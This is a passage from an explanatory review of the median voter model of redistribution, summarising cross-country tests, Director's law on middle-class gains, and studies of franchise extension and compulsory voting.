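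In a 1996 comparison of 49 countries, Roberto Perotti measured the position of the middle class by the share of income going to people between the 40th and 80th percentiles. He found no significant link between this share and the marginal tax rate, even among democracies. Of six types of tax and spending, only social security and welfare showed a significant link in the predicted direction. The income data were old and of poor quality, and later researchers disagree about whether they measure income before or after tax. Milanovic treats them as income after tax, while Karabarbounis (2010), in *One Dollar, One Vote*, describes them as income before tax.

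### Household surveys from 24 countries

Milanovic avoided these problems by using the Luxembourg Income Study, a database that makes national household surveys comparable. The sample contained 79 surveys from 24 countries, nearly all of them democracies at the time. Milanovic ranked people by market income and calculated how much taxes and cash benefits changed each group's share of total income. On average, the half of people with the lowest market incomes had 19.4 percent of market income and 32.1 percent of disposable income.

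Milanovic's statistical model allowed for lasting differences between countries. For each percentage point less of market income the poorest half received, it gained one point more from redistribution, which made up the whole difference. When he counted public pensions as market income, redistribution made up 70 percent of the difference.

Part of this relationship is arithmetic. Under Meltzer and Richard's tax, a rate of about 41 percent would produce the average gain of 12.7 points. If that rate never changed, each point of market income that the poorest half lost would still raise its gain by 0.41 points, because it would pay less tax and receive the same payment. Milanovic's estimates are larger, and even the lower one would require a fixed tax of 70 percent. Taxes and benefits therefore did more for the poor when market incomes were more unequal, by a larger amount than a fixed 41 percent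 tax would produce, though not necessarily because voters demanded it.

The results for middle earners, whose votes are supposed to drive the model, are much weaker. Milanovic defined middle earners as the fifth and sixth tenths of the population. When their share of market income was one percentage point lower, their net loss from redistribution was 0.44 points smaller. That is close to what an unchanged 41 percent tax would produce, so it is not evidence that poorer middle earners voted for a higher tax. Counting pensions as market income lowered the estimate only slightly, to 0.39, but made it less precise, and the regression then explained almost none of the variation. Milanovic concluded that the median voter hypothesis fails for the most clearly redistributive benefits, such as unemployment benefit and social assistance, because middle earners receive little from them.

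Scervini (2009), in *The Empirics of the Median Voter*, repeated Milanovic's test with 104 surveys from 24 countries, taken from 1967 to 2006. Scervini left out surveys that recorded only after-tax income, some of which Milanovic had used, and did not count public pensions as redistribution. More unequal countries again achieved a larger percentage cut in the Gini coefficient in almost every version of the test. But the effect of a group's market income on what it received from redistribution was weakest for the fourth to sixth tenths of the population, where the decisive voter should be. Middle earners also received less when the richest tenth was further ahead of them, although the model implies they would then have more to gain from taxing the rich.

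### Changes within countries

Kenworthy and Pontusson (2005), in *Rising Inequality and the Politics of Redistribution in Affluent Countries*, found that market inequality rose in most of the countries they studied over the 1980s and 1990s, and that redistribution rose most where inequality had risen most. *The Political puzzle of rising inequality* reports that inequality and redistribution moved together in nine of their ten countries, with the United States as the exception.

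This may be weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because voters may have had little to do with it. Kenworthy and Pontusson traced much of the rise in inequality to changes in employment. When people lose their jobs, market inequality goes up and the government pays more unemployment benefit under existing rules. Kenworthy and Pontusson also measured redistribution in points, a measure that would rise with inequality under a constant tax.

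Luebker tested the percentage measure on 110 surveys from 26 countries and territories, taken between 1967 and 2006. Across countries, Luebker found no relationship between the market Gini and the share of inequality that taxes and benefits removed. Within countries, a 10-point rise in the market Gini came with an increase of nearly 6 percentage points in that share. After Luebker controlled for unemployment and the proportion of people aged 65 and over, the increase shrank to about 2 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

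A defender of Meltzer and Richard's model could object to controlling for age. Pensioners count as poorer voters in the model, so the control removes part of what the model is meant to explain. This objection does not apply to unemployment benefits that rise automatically.

Countries also differed greatly in how much of the rise in market inequality they offset. In Luebker's data, Germany's market Gini rose by 0.40 points a year between 1973 and 2004, but its disposable Gini rose by only 0.04. In the United States, the figures from 1979 to 2004 were 0.33 and 0.29. The model does not explain why two democracies with rising inequality differed so much.

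### The largest recent test

The 2023 study by Huber and colleagues covers 21 rich countries from 1969 to 2019, with 504 yearly observations. They left out all households with elderly members, which removes the pension problem, and measured redistribution as the percentage reduction in the Gini coefficient. A larger gap between average and median income went with less redistribution, and this result was statistically strong in every version they tried. It also held when they replaced redistribution with the generosity of sickness and unemployment benefits.

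Other factors explained redistribution better. The share of government seats that left-wing parties had held since 1946 and the share of workers in unions together accounted for 42 percent of its variation. Once Huber and colleagues added further controls, voter turnout had the largest effect.

These estimates mostly compare countries, since lasting differences between countries account for 78 percent of the variation in redistribution. Strong unions can both narrow pay differences and campaign for generous benefits, so countries with them may have low inequality and high redistribution for the same reason. The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that unequal democracies redistribute more, but weaker evidence that inequality itself reduces redistribution.

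The finding that holds across different data and measures is that taxes and benefits in rich countries usually offset part of a rise in market income inequality. Much of this offset happens under existing rules, and there is little evidence that the median earner then secures a higher tax.

### What voters know and want

Kenworthy and McCall (2008), in *Inequality, public opinion and redistribution*, divide the model's prediction into four steps, all of which must hold. People must know how unequal market incomes are. Middle earners must want more redistribution when inequality is higher. They must express this through votes, polls or organized groups, and the government must respond.

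Surveys cast doubt on the first two steps. Between 1980 and 2000, inequality rose in several rich democracies, but the share of people who thought the government should reduce income differences hardly changed. People tend to underestimate inequality and to think they are closer to the middle than they are. This cannot be the whole explanation, because poorer people consistently support redistribution more than richer people do, so they must have some idea of where they stand. Also, if 60 to 70 percent of people already agree that the government should reduce income differences, their answers may not show whether they want it to do more.

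Hope of upward mobility could also weaken demand for redistribution, as in Bénabou and Ok's theory. The cross-country tests offer little direct evidence on this because they do not measure the incomes people expect. Karabarbounis compares each country with itself over time, which rules out lasting differences in mobility between countries as an explanation for those results but does not test the theory. The laboratory votes in Irvine are better evidence that mobility can lower a tax.

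Middle earners may value benefits mainly as insurance. Karl Ove Moene and Michael Wallerstein argue that this can reverse the prediction, because people want less insurance when their incomes are lower. A fall in the median income would then reduce support for unemployment and sickness benefits, even though it increases the middle earner's gain from a flat payment. They found that more unequal countries spent less on programmes that protect people against losing their income, but found no relationship for benefits that everyone receives. Milanovic also suggests that middle earners might support benefits they rarely collect because they value the insurance.

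Voters may also care about things other than income. Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser found lower social spending where racial and ethnic divisions were deeper, and Huber and colleagues found less redistribution where immigrants made up more of the population. Lind proposed that inequality increases redistribution only in less divided societies, and Karabarbounis found some support for this. Religion can also divide poorer voters. The evidence on these divisions is hard to interpret because they change slowly and few countries have comparable measures over time, so researchers mostly compare countries that differ in many other ways. Results on linguistic divisions also depend on whether the index accounts for how different the languages are.

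Pontusson and Rueda question whether the median earner is the right person to study. Because this voter rarely gains on balance from taxes and cash benefits, they expect demand for redistribution to come from the core supporters of left-wing parties, if those supporters are much poorer than the median.

### Unequal influence

Even if most voters want more redistribution, the government may respond more to the rich. In 2012 Martin Gilens compared what Americans at different income levels wanted with the policies the government adopted, and found that policy followed the preferences of affluent people more closely. Larry Bartels found that US senators' votes reflected the opinions of their wealthier constituents much more than those of poorer ones.

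Researchers have since applied Gilens's method to Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. In all four, governments responded more to people with high incomes than to those with middle or low incomes. The difference was smaller under left-leaning governments, except in Norway, but those governments still favoured the affluent.

Such comparisons can't easily separate influence from agreement. If rich and middle earners both want a tax cut and get it, we can't tell whose opinion mattered. Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen argue that researchers should look at people's material interests instead of their survey answers, and that governments have done much to compensate low and middle earners by transferring more to them from the rich.

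Whether this is adequate compensation again depends on the measure. Suppose a poor and a rich household earn 40 and 60, and the government moves a tenth of the rich household's income to the poor one, leaving them with 46 and 54. If they earn 20 and 80 instead, the transfer under the same policy rises from 6 to 8, and from 13 to 29 percent of the poor household's final income. The government is doing more by that measure, but the poor household ends up with 28 instead of 46.

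If the rich had as much influence in 1980 as they do now, their influence alone cannot explain why tax and benefit systems have since become less redistributive in many countries. Pontusson (2023), in *The Comparative Politics of Inequality and Redistribution in Liberal Democracies*, argues for treating the political bias towards the rich as varying between countries and periods. That would fit the large effects of turnout and unions in the data of Huber and colleagues, since both help poorer people influence policy.

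### Separate measures for the poor, the middle and the rich

Defenders of the model reply that the predicted link between inequality and redistribution appears with the right measure. Milanovic argued that it appears when inequality is measured in income before tax, and later answered objections in *Four Critiques of the Redistribution Hypothesis* (2012). Karabarbounis makes the strongest case for the median earner by including the incomes of the poor and the rich in the same test.

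The data cover 14 rich countries between 1975 and 2001. Karabarbounis used the pre-tax earnings of full-time workers, so unemployment and retirement do not directly raise measured inequality. The test compares each country with itself over time. It relates earnings in one three-year period to social spending in the next, which limits reverse causation. The table shows how social spending, as a share of national income, changed when one of the three workers' earnings rose by 10 percent relative to the average and the other two did not change.

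| Worker whose relative earnings rise by 10 percent | Change in social spending |
|---|---|
| Low earner (10th percentile) | +10.1% |
| Median earner | −14.4% |
| High earner (90th percentile) | −10.6% |

The estimate for the median earner supports Meltzer and Richard, because spending is higher when the median earner is poorer relative to the average. But inequality seldom changes in only one part of the distribution. If low and median earners both fall 10 percent behind the average while high earners move 10 percent ahead, the three effects together lower spending by about 6 percent. This may explain why studies with a single measure of inequality found so little effect.

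Karabarbounis interprets the pattern as "one dollar, one vote": as a group becomes richer, policy moves towards what that group wants. The rich want less redistribution than the median earner and the poor want more, so redistributive spending falls when the rich gain and rises when the poor do. International survey data fit this account. Moving up one step on a ten-step income scale made people 1.0 to 1.6 percent more likely to take part in politics, for example by signing petitions. The rise in spending when the poor gain could also have other causes. When low earners earn more, they qualify for fewer means-tested benefits, which leaves more of the budget for middle earners and could make middle earners more willing to pay for it.

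Karabarbounis uses the estimates to compare the United States with Finland, France, the Netherlands and Sweden. From 1980 to 2001, social spending as a share of national income grew by about 11 percent in these European countries and by 8 percent in the United States. American median earners fell further behind the average, which on its own would have made US spending grow about 15 percent more than European spending. American low earners also fell further behind, which offset this effect. The rising earnings of the American rich then brought US spending growth below Europe's.

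The result for the median earner is less secure than the other two. The median's effect is insignificant and often has the wrong sign unless the poor and the rich are also included. Even with them included, it loses statistical significance under some other assumptions about how errors are related over time. The result also concerns total social spending, more than half of which goes on pensions and health care in many countries, and health spending showed no clear link with any of the three measures.

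## Middle-class gains from redistribution

Most tests of the median voter model concern how much a country redistributes, but an older claim concerns who benefits. In the 1960s the economist Aaron Director argued that governments spend mainly for the benefit of the middle classes, while the rich and the poor pay much of the tax that funds this spending. Stigler (1970) published the idea in *Director's Law of Public Income Redistribution*. He reasoned that because governments can take resources nobody would hand over voluntarily, any group that controls the government will use it to improve its own position, and that under certain conditions this group is the middle class.

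Goldberg's *On Positive Theories of Redistribution* (1976) lists Stigler's examples of redistribution that benefits the middle class, including Social Security, farm support, urban renewal, public education, minimum wage laws and tax exemptions for churches. Many of these programmes look like help for the poor, so seeing this means tracing who pays and who benefits. For example, a farm policy that raises food prices takes a larger share of a poor family's budget than of a rich family's, and the farmers who sell the most gain the most. Gordon Tullock reached a similar conclusion in 1971, but thought most redistribution moves money among middle-class people.

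Meltzer and Richard's model cannot produce this pattern. Everyone in it receives the same payment, so any tax that helps the middle earner helps the poor more. Director's law assumes that a majority can decide who receives the benefits as well as who pays.

### Bargaining among three groups

Suppose three groups of equal size earn 20, 40 and 100 per person, and any two can outvote the third. The government can collect at most 18 from each rich person. The poor and the middle could vote for this tax and take 9 each. The rich could offer the middle 12 to vote with them, which would save the rich 6 and leave the poor with nothing. The poor could respond by accepting 4 and leaving 14 to the middle. The bidding ends with the middle receiving nearly all of the 18, whichever side it joins.

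The poor gain almost nothing here, but they do not pay either. For Director's law to hold, the middle class and the rich would also have to tax the poor, or spend the poor's taxes on things that other people use.

The middle is in a strong position only if the poor and the rich cannot make a deal. Suppose the middle is about to receive 17 and the poor 1, all paid by the rich. The poor and the rich could instead agree that the rich pay a tax of 8, all of it to the poor. The rich would save 10, the poor would gain 7, and the middle would get nothing. If every alliance is possible, there is always one that can overturn the current division, as with the cake in the section on whole tax schedules.

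Elkjær and Iversen, in *Democracy, Class Interests, and Redistribution*, expect alliances of the poor and the rich to be rare because the poor want high taxes on everyone else, while the rich want hardly any taxes or transfers. This argument is good when the dispute is about the size of the budget, but weaker when both groups would rather have money than a service that the middle uses.

### The poor and the rich against the middle

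In 1996 the economists Dennis Epple and Richard Romano described a case they called "ends against the middle". It concerns public services that people can also buy privately, such as schooling. Rich families who pay for private schools want the lowest possible school tax. Poor families use the public schools, but may also prefer a low tax because they need the money for food and rent. Middle earners want the most spending on public schools.

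Suppose five households, from poorest to richest, want school taxes of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 0 percent. The median of these rates is 3 percent, so the second-poorest household is the decisive voter. The two poorest households and the richest one outvote the middle earner, who wants 4 percent, so schools receive less than the middle earner would like. This pattern arises only if demand for schooling rises fast enough with income to outweigh a richer family's larger tax bill.

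Alliances can differ by programme. *It's the middle that matters* (2025) finds that middle earners tend to side with high earners on welfare benefits limited to people with low incomes.

### Electoral systems and social distance

Torben Iversen and David Soskice argued in 2006 that the electoral system affects which partner middle earners choose. In a two-party system, they have to choose between a centre-left and a centre-right party, and either might favour its core supporters once in office. The table shows what a middle earner might gain or lose.

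| Party | Keeps its promise | Favours its core supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Centre-left | +10 | −8 |
| Centre-right | +4 | 0 |

The centre-left party promises the middle earner more, but if it moves left it will tax the middle to help the poor. If the centre-right party moves right, it will only cut taxes and benefits. If each party has a one-in-two chance of breaking its promise, the middle earner expects to gain 1 from the centre-left and 2 from the centre-right, and so votes for the centre-right. If the chance is one in four, the expected gains are 5.5 from the centre-left and 3 from the centre-right, so the centre-left is the better choice.

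Under proportional representation, the middle class can have its own party. This party can leave a coalition that tries to tax its voters, so it can more safely join the left and share the proceeds of taxing the rich. The theory therefore predicts more redistribution under proportional representation. In *Why do majoritarian systems benefit the right?*, Liñeira and Riera (2024) also use middle earners' votes to explain why right-wing parties tend to govern under majoritarian rules. But electoral systems rarely change, so most of the evidence comes from comparing countries that also differ in other ways, such as the strength of their unions.

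Noam Lupu and Jonas Pontusson proposed in 2011 that the middle class sides with whichever group is closer to it in income. If the poor, middle and rich earn 30, 40 and 80, the middle earns a third more than the poor but half as much as the rich, so it should support redistribution. If they earn 20, 40 and 60, the middle is proportionally closer to the rich and should support less redistribution. In this theory, the middle's distance from each end matters more than overall inequality.

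Elkjær and Iversen tested these ideas on 110 household surveys from 18 rich democracies between 1974 and 2016. They added the estimated value of public services to incomes and left out households with no market income, most of which are retired. They treated the fifth income decile as the middle class. When the middle was further ahead of the poor, transfers to the poor made up a larger share of their income, the opposite of what Lupu and Pontusson's theory suggests. Elkjær and Iversen explain this as insurance, since middle earners have more to lose from falling into poverty when the gap is wide.

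This result is weaker than it looks, because a fixed benefit makes up a larger share of a poor household's income when its earnings fall, even if voters' preferences stay the same. The finding on parties is easier to interpret. Countries transferred more to both the middle and the poor after periods when left-wing parties held more of the government's seats, as expected if the left governs for an alliance of both groups.

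### Net gains by income group

In the same data, the middle class on average received more in benefits and services than it paid in tax. Its net gain was 9.3 percent of its own income, or 5 percent of the top tenth's income. The result varied widely. In Ireland in 2010 the middle class gained the equivalent of 14 percent of the top tenth's income, while in the Netherlands in 1993 it paid in a net 6 percent. But Elkjær and Iversen found no case in which money moved on balance from the poor to the middle class. Their evidence therefore supports Director's law in that the rich pay and the middle class usually gains, but contradicts its claim that the poor also pay.

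The middle class's gain from redistribution stayed stable as a share of the top tenth's income while inequality rose. Elkjær and Iversen interpret this as a sign that the middle class has kept its power. An unchanged tax system could have a similar effect, but they respond that rich people keep finding new ways to avoid tax, so governments have to keep changing the rules just to collect the same share.

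Official accounts for the United Kingdom also show large gains for the poor. The Office for National Statistics adjusts incomes for household size and counts the state pension as a cash benefit. These are its averages for the financial year ending in 2024:

| Income measure | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Before taxes and benefits | £9,600 | £116,600 |
| After cash benefits and direct taxes | £15,200 | £85,600 |
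| After indirect taxes and public services too | £25,700 | £85,100 |

Cash benefits and direct taxes raised the incomes of the poorest fifth by £5,600. Services such as health care and schools, minus taxes on spending, added another £10,500. For the richest fifth, the value of these services and the taxes on spending were nearly equal. Median income was £38,900 before all taxes and benefits and £41,900 after them. This suggests a modest gain in the middle, although the median household may differ between the two measures.

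A fair test has to include services. In *Political economy of Director's law*, Scervini points out that most studies measure only cash, while Stigler's argument was largely about other kinds of spending. Scervini's own analysis of cash alone found that the middle class gained a negligible amount. In the British accounts, services benefit the poorest fifth far more than the richest. But researchers usually value a service at what it costs to provide, and a poor household might prefer a smaller amount in cash.

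In the United States, the treatment of pensions changes the picture for the middle. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026) counts Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health insurance programmes for older people, as income that people have before transfers. On this definition, most transfers go to the poorest two fifths of households, and the fourth and richest fifths usually receive less than 2 percent of their income from them. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, used the agency's data for 2021 but counted Social Security and Medicare as benefits. After federal taxes, the gains were then:

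| Fifth of households | Net gain as a share of market income |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 216% |
| Second | 63% |
| Middle | 23% |
| Fourth | 1% |

Middle-income households gain when these programmes are counted, but the poor gain far more in proportion to their income. Temporary pandemic payments made 2021 unusual, and heavy government borrowing allowed four of the five income groups to gain at the same time. The Tax Foundation found that redistribution ran in the same direction in 2019, when the federal government moved more than $1.1 trillion to the poorest 60 percent of households.

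### Changes since Stigler wrote

Stigler's description may fit the 1960s better than recent decades. According to the Congressional Budget Office, between 1979 and 2022 Medicaid and a related programme for children, which provide health care for people with low incomes, grew from 9 to 48 percent of the poorest fifth's income before transfers. Refundable tax credits, such as the Earned Income Tax Credit, grew from 1 to 12 percent of that income. Meanwhile, the middle three fifths' share of income after taxes and transfers fell by 6 percentage points, and the top 1 percent's share rose from 7 to 14 percent. A dominant middle class would presumably have used taxes to prevent this.

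Goldberg argues that a theory of who controls the government should explain changes in taxes and spending rather than totals like these, which include programmes that earlier voters set up. Creating Social Security redistributed money, but continuing it does not, because people already expect it and have planned around it.

The difference matters for the US tax law of 2025. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that households would gain on average between 2026 and 2034. The lowest tenth would lose about $1,200 a year, mainly through cuts to Medicaid and food assistance, while the highest tenth would gain $13,600, according to a report by nm.news, a local news site. The poorest tenth would still receive about $6,000 a year more than it pays in federal taxes, so a yearly account would count it as gaining from redistribution even though the law made it worse off. Neither Director's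 law nor Meltzer and Richard's model would predict a gain at the top and a loss at the bottom. The size of the gain depends on the baseline, because much of it comes from renewing tax cuts that were due to expire.

Goldberg also rejects the implication of Stigler's and Tullock's work that the poor would do better with less government. Even if the middle class received most of the benefits, cuts could still hurt the poor. In the British and American accounts, the poorest households have the most to lose from cuts relative to their income.

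### Lifetimes and insurance

Yearly accounts can make saving look like redistribution. Suppose that for 40 years a middle earner pays 6 more in tax each year than they receive in benefits, and then for 20 years of retirement receives 12 more each year than they pay. Each year's accounts show workers supporting low-income pensioners, but this person breaks even over their lifetime. The British data suggest that this effect is large. In the year ending in 2024, 90.1 percent of people in retired households received more than they paid, compared with 45.8 percent of people in other households.

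Measured over a lifetime, redistribution could favour either low earners or the middle class. Low earners pay less tax during their working lives, which increases their net gain. But they also tend to die younger, so they draw a pension for fewer years, and their children tend to leave education earlier. Milanovic's evidence for the middle class's influence nearly disappeared without pensions, and he left open whether the middle class gains from transfers in the long run. Yearly figures cannot settle whether Director's law holds over a lifetime.

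Yearly accounts also leave out the value of benefits as insurance. When Elkjær and Iversen included a rough estimate of this value, based on the risk of losing work, the middle class's average gain rose from 9.3 to 16 percent of its income. By this reasoning, some spending on the poor also benefits the middle class, but the estimate depends on how much people dislike risk.

### When the middle prefers lower taxes on the rich

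Middle earners do not always gain from taking more from the rich. Dai and Tian (2023), in *Voting on Redistribution with Retaining Top Talent*, model a vote among people's favourite tax schedules, as in the section on whole tax schedules. Under certain conditions, the median earner's favourite again wins and takes from both the rich and the poor, as Director's law predicts. The model adds two limits, because the most skilled people can move abroad if the tax leaves them worse off than they would be there, and the poorest can protest.

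Suppose 10 of a country's 100 people are top earners who pay 30 each, enough to give everyone 3. If a tax of 40 made four of them leave, the other six would pay 240, or 2.5 for each of the 96 people who remain. Middle earners would vote for the lower tax, although they would gain more from the higher one if top earners could not leave. In Dai and Tian's model, the two limits together make the winning schedule less progressive, with higher marginal rates on low earners and lower ones on high earners.

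The evidence on this threat is mixed. Dai and Tian cite studies finding that migration by highly skilled people responds strongly to income tax. Elkjær and Iversen found no sign that open capital markets or trade reduced transfers to the middle, but the top tenth paid a smaller share of its income when a country traded more. The highest incomes in their data are capped, so we can learn little from them about the very rich, who may find it easiest to leave.

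## Changes in who votes

Household accounts show who gains from taxes and benefits, but not whose votes led to those gains. Changes in voting law are a better test of how votes affect redistribution. When a government removes a barrier that kept poorer people from voting, the median voter is almost immediately someone poorer, even though no one's income has changed.

Theory also makes a firmer prediction about changes in who votes than about changes in inequality. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013), in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, compare two societies, both with an average income of 4. In the first, a third of people earn 2, a third earn 3 and a third earn 7. In the second, the three incomes are 0, 4 and 8. The median voter in the first society earns less than the average and wants a tax. The second society is more unequal, but its median voter earns exactly the average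 and wants no tax. Even in the model, then, higher inequality can lower the tax, but giving the vote to people poorer than the current voters cannot.

### Comparing places that change at different times

Suppose two states each spend 100 per person. One abolishes a restriction on voting and spends 130 five years later, while the other keeps it and spends 120. Both states went through the same recession and rise in prices, so we can attribute only the extra 10 to the new voters. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. When many states change their laws at different dates, each state serves as a comparison for the others until it changes its own law.

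The method assumes that spending in both states would have moved in parallel if neither had changed its law. Researchers can check whether it did so before the change, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without it. The most serious risk is that a popular movement wins the vote for poorer people and also wins higher spending by other means. The estimate would then include the movement's own influence.

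### Poll taxes and literacy tests

Southern US states long kept poor and Black citizens from voting by charging a fee to vote, called a poll tax, and requiring a literacy test to register. Husted and Kenny (1997), in *The Effect of the Expansion of the Voting Franchise*, studied 46 states from 1950 to 1988, when these barriers fell. Turnout rose, especially among the poor, so the pivotal voter had a lower income. Welfare spending rose sharply, but other spending did not change. The increase went to the most redistributive part of the budget, which supports the median voter model in one respect. Husted and Kenny also attribute part of the rise in welfare spending to the removal of Republicans from state governments, which new voters may have helped cause.

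Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, examined the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which ended literacy tests in the South. They write that officials applied the tests so unfairly that they were really tests of skin color. Between 1964 and 1968, the share of Black citizens registered to vote rose from 33.8 to 56.5 percent in southern states that had used the tests, and from 60 to 71.4 percent in those that had not.

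Counties with many Black residents might have received more state money after 1965 even without the Act, because of school desegregation or a change in public attitudes. Cascio and Washington therefore measured how far state money shifted towards such counties in states that had used the tests, and subtracted the shift in southern states that had not. For every 10 percentage points of Black population, a county received an additional 5 percent in state transfers per person over the next decade and a half, or 12.4 percent in the average county. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) reports a later estimate of 16.4 percent from the same researchers. Before the Act, the state supplied nearly 40 percent of local revenue in the South, so the 12.4 percent increase added about 5 percent to the local budget.

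Nearly three quarters of these transfers paid for schools, and the share of Black teenagers enrolled in school rose in the same places. The South had no Black governors and few Black legislators at the time, so white politicians who wanted Black votes must have been mainly responsible for the transfers. Governor George Wallace of Alabama, for example, had promised permanent segregation in 1963 but was courting Black voters in the 1970s.

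Black voters were a minority, and the median voter model gives no special weight to a minority that enters the electorate. The result better fits models of competing parties, in which parties have some reason to spend money on people who can vote and no reason to offer anything to people who can't. The study provides little evidence about taxes, since it traces where the states sent their money but not who paid.

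### Votes for women

Twenty-nine US states let women vote before the Nineteenth Amendment extended the right nationwide in 1920. *Did Women's Suffrage Change the Size and Scope of Government?* (Lott and Kenny, 1999) uses the different dates to study 48 states between 1870 and 1940. It estimates that women's suffrage raised state spending by 14 percent immediately, 21 percent after 25 years and 28 percent after 45 years, as more women voted. Revenue rose by similar amounts.

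Twelve states had to accept the amendment without having approved it. If a general change in attitudes had caused both suffrage and higher spending, spending should have risen less in these states than in those that chose suffrage, but the increases were very similar. This is the study's best evidence that the new votes themselves raised spending.

Other parts of the study are less convincing. Lott and Kenny found no clear effect on property taxes or on spending on education, social services and highways, which together made up 41 percent of state budgets. The estimate for total spending became smaller and less certain when they left out transport and the years with the most extreme changes.

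Women's suffrage is a poor test of whether a lower median income raises taxes. Most women lived with men who could already vote, so the median voter's household income probably changed little. Lott and Kenny expect women to want more redistribution because they earned less than men and risked losing a husband's income through divorce.

*Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) covers public health rather than the whole budget. Local public health spending rose suddenly after states let women vote, and it paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide.

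The increase in total spending may not extend beyond the United States. *What do women want?* covers 46 countries and finds that women's suffrage did not, on average, raise social spending or total spending. Because a country's own politics may affect when it lets women vote, the study predicts the date of suffrage from how suffrage spread across the world. It also notes that women tended to be more conservative than men in the first half of the twentieth century, so a large effect on spending would be surprising.

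### Electronic ballots in Brazil

A government can unintentionally deprive people of a vote by making the ballot difficult to fill in. Until 1994, Brazilians voted by writing a candidate's name or number on a paper form with only written instructions. In 1998, a voter in São Paulo faced 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. According to the 1991 census, 23 percent of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note. Election officials had to discard many blank and mistaken ballots.

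The government then introduced a voting machine with a keypad like a telephone's. It showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who typed a number that did not exist. There were too few machines for the 1998 election, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received them. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared places just above this limit with places just below it, which should otherwise have been alike. The machines cut uncounted votes by more than 10 percent of turnout, with larger effects where more people were illiterate. Left-wing parties gained, and since turnout did not change, the difference came from whose votes officials counted.

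The rest of the country received the machines in 2002, which allowed a second comparison, this time of state budgets. A state with 80 percent of its voters in large municipalities gained most of its new votes in 1998, while a state with only 30 percent gained most of them in 2002. Health spending, prenatal visits and birth weights grew faster in states with more voters in large municipalities than in other states between the 1994 and 1998 elections, and more slowly over the next four years. Another cause could explain this pattern only if its effect sped up and slowed down at the same dates.

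Fujiwara estimates that the machines in effect gave the vote to about a tenth of the electorate. As a result, the share of state budgets spent on health care rose by 3.4 percentage points, a 34 percent increase in health spending over eight years. Among mothers with little education, the share with more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points and low-weight births became less common, while better-educated mothers saw no change in either. Poorer Brazilians rely on public clinics while richer ones often pay for private care, so this counts as redistribution, but it happened through what states bought.

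### Tax revenue and inequality in new democracies

Evidence on whole countries is less consistent. Several studies by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, which Fujiwara cites as evidence of an effect, estimated that government spending rose with democratization. Peter Lindert linked the spread of democracy in rich countries to higher public spending, particularly on education. But Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found little effect of democracy on policy or inequality in rich countries.

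Acemoglu and colleagues used data on 184 countries from 1960 to 2010 to compare each country with itself before and after it became democratic. In the long run, democracy was associated with a rise of about 16 percent in tax revenue as a share of national income, for example from 20 to 23 percent. They found no reliable effect on inequality. They present these results as correlations and warn that the inequality data are lower in quality than the tax data.

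Acemoglu and colleagues suggest several reasons why higher taxes might not reduce inequality. Wealthy people who lose formal power may invest in lobbying or in control of political parties. Inequality did rise after democratization where a few people owned most of the land, which fits this account. Democracy can also open up jobs and businesses to people whom the old regime shut out, and some of them will do much better than others. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that this happened in South Africa, where inequality rose after 1994. Finally, the middle class may gain most, as in Director's law. Both taxes and inequality tended to rise more after democratization in countries where the middle class was richer compared with the poor and the rich.

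Across the franchise studies, extending the vote affects spending on particular services more reliably than it affects inequality. This makes political sense, because a government can please new voters by building a clinic in their district without agreeing on a new tax schedule. The effect on tax progressivity is harder to judge, because these studies mostly measure total revenue or one kind of tax. A rise in revenue from 20 to 23 percent of national income could come from a higher tax rate on high incomes or from a sales tax that takes a larger share of low incomes.

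### Compulsory voting

Many poorer people have the right to vote and do not use it, so fining people who stay at home could also make the median voter poorer. Anthony Fowler studied Australia, whose states made voting compulsory at different dates. Turnout rose greatly and the Labor Party won a larger share of the vote in state elections. Studies of Switzerland and Austria reached opposite conclusions about whether compulsory voting matters for policy:

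| | Canton of Vaud, Switzerland | Austrian states |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Compulsory from 1925 to 1948 | Rules varied by state and election, 1949 to 2010 |
| Enforcement | Police collected fines at people's homes | Authorities almost never fined anyone |
| Rise in turnout | Almost 30 percentage points | About 10 percentage points |
| Outcome | Support for left-wing positions in federal referendums | State spending and party vote shares |
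| Effect | Up to 20 percentage points | None detected |

Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid (2016) studied Vaud in *Does Compulsory Voting Increase Support for Leftist Policy?* Voters there answered the same federal questions as voters in the other cantons, including some on income tax, pensions and health insurance. Nobody had tailored the questions to one canton's electorate, which removes a common problem with comparing elections. A fine for not voting takes a larger share of a small income, so Bechtel and colleagues expected it to bring out low earners in particular.

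The largest estimate is hard to explain by new voters alone. The 20-point increase was about 80 percent of the starting level, so support rose from roughly 25 to 45 percent. If turnout rose from 60 to 90 of every 100 citizens, votes for the left-wing position would have risen from 15 to about 40. If the original voters did not change their minds, about 25 of the 30 new voters supported the left. That is a very high proportion even for low earners, so either the typical effect was smaller or regular voters shifted too.

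Careless voting could account for part of the increase. If the 30 new voters had chosen at random, 15 of them would have supported the left-wing position, and total support would have risen to 33 percent. Bechtel and colleagues reply in *If voting were mandatory, the U.S. would shift to the left. Discuss* that the increase was stable over time, which they find hard to reconcile with random voting. However, Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid (2018), in *Compulsory voting, habit formation, and political participation*, found that the gain in turnout disappeared soon after Vaud stopped requiring people to vote.

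*Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* (Hoffman, León and Lombardi, 2015) studies many changes in Austria's compulsory voting laws, including a 1992 federal amendment that ended compulsory voting in parliamentary elections in the four states that still had it. Compulsory voting did not clearly change total state spending or the left's share of the vote. The data are consistent with anything from a 0.9 percent fall in spending to a 7.1 percent rise, so a modest increase remains possible. Between 15 and 30 percent of the extra voters cast invalid ballots, so most of the new votes could have affected the result.

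The studies probably disagree for several reasons. Hoffman and colleagues measured what governments did, while the Swiss study measured what people voted for, and one canton's votes seldom decide a federal referendum. Taxes were also unlikely to change in Austrian states, because the federal government collects over 95 percent of taxes.
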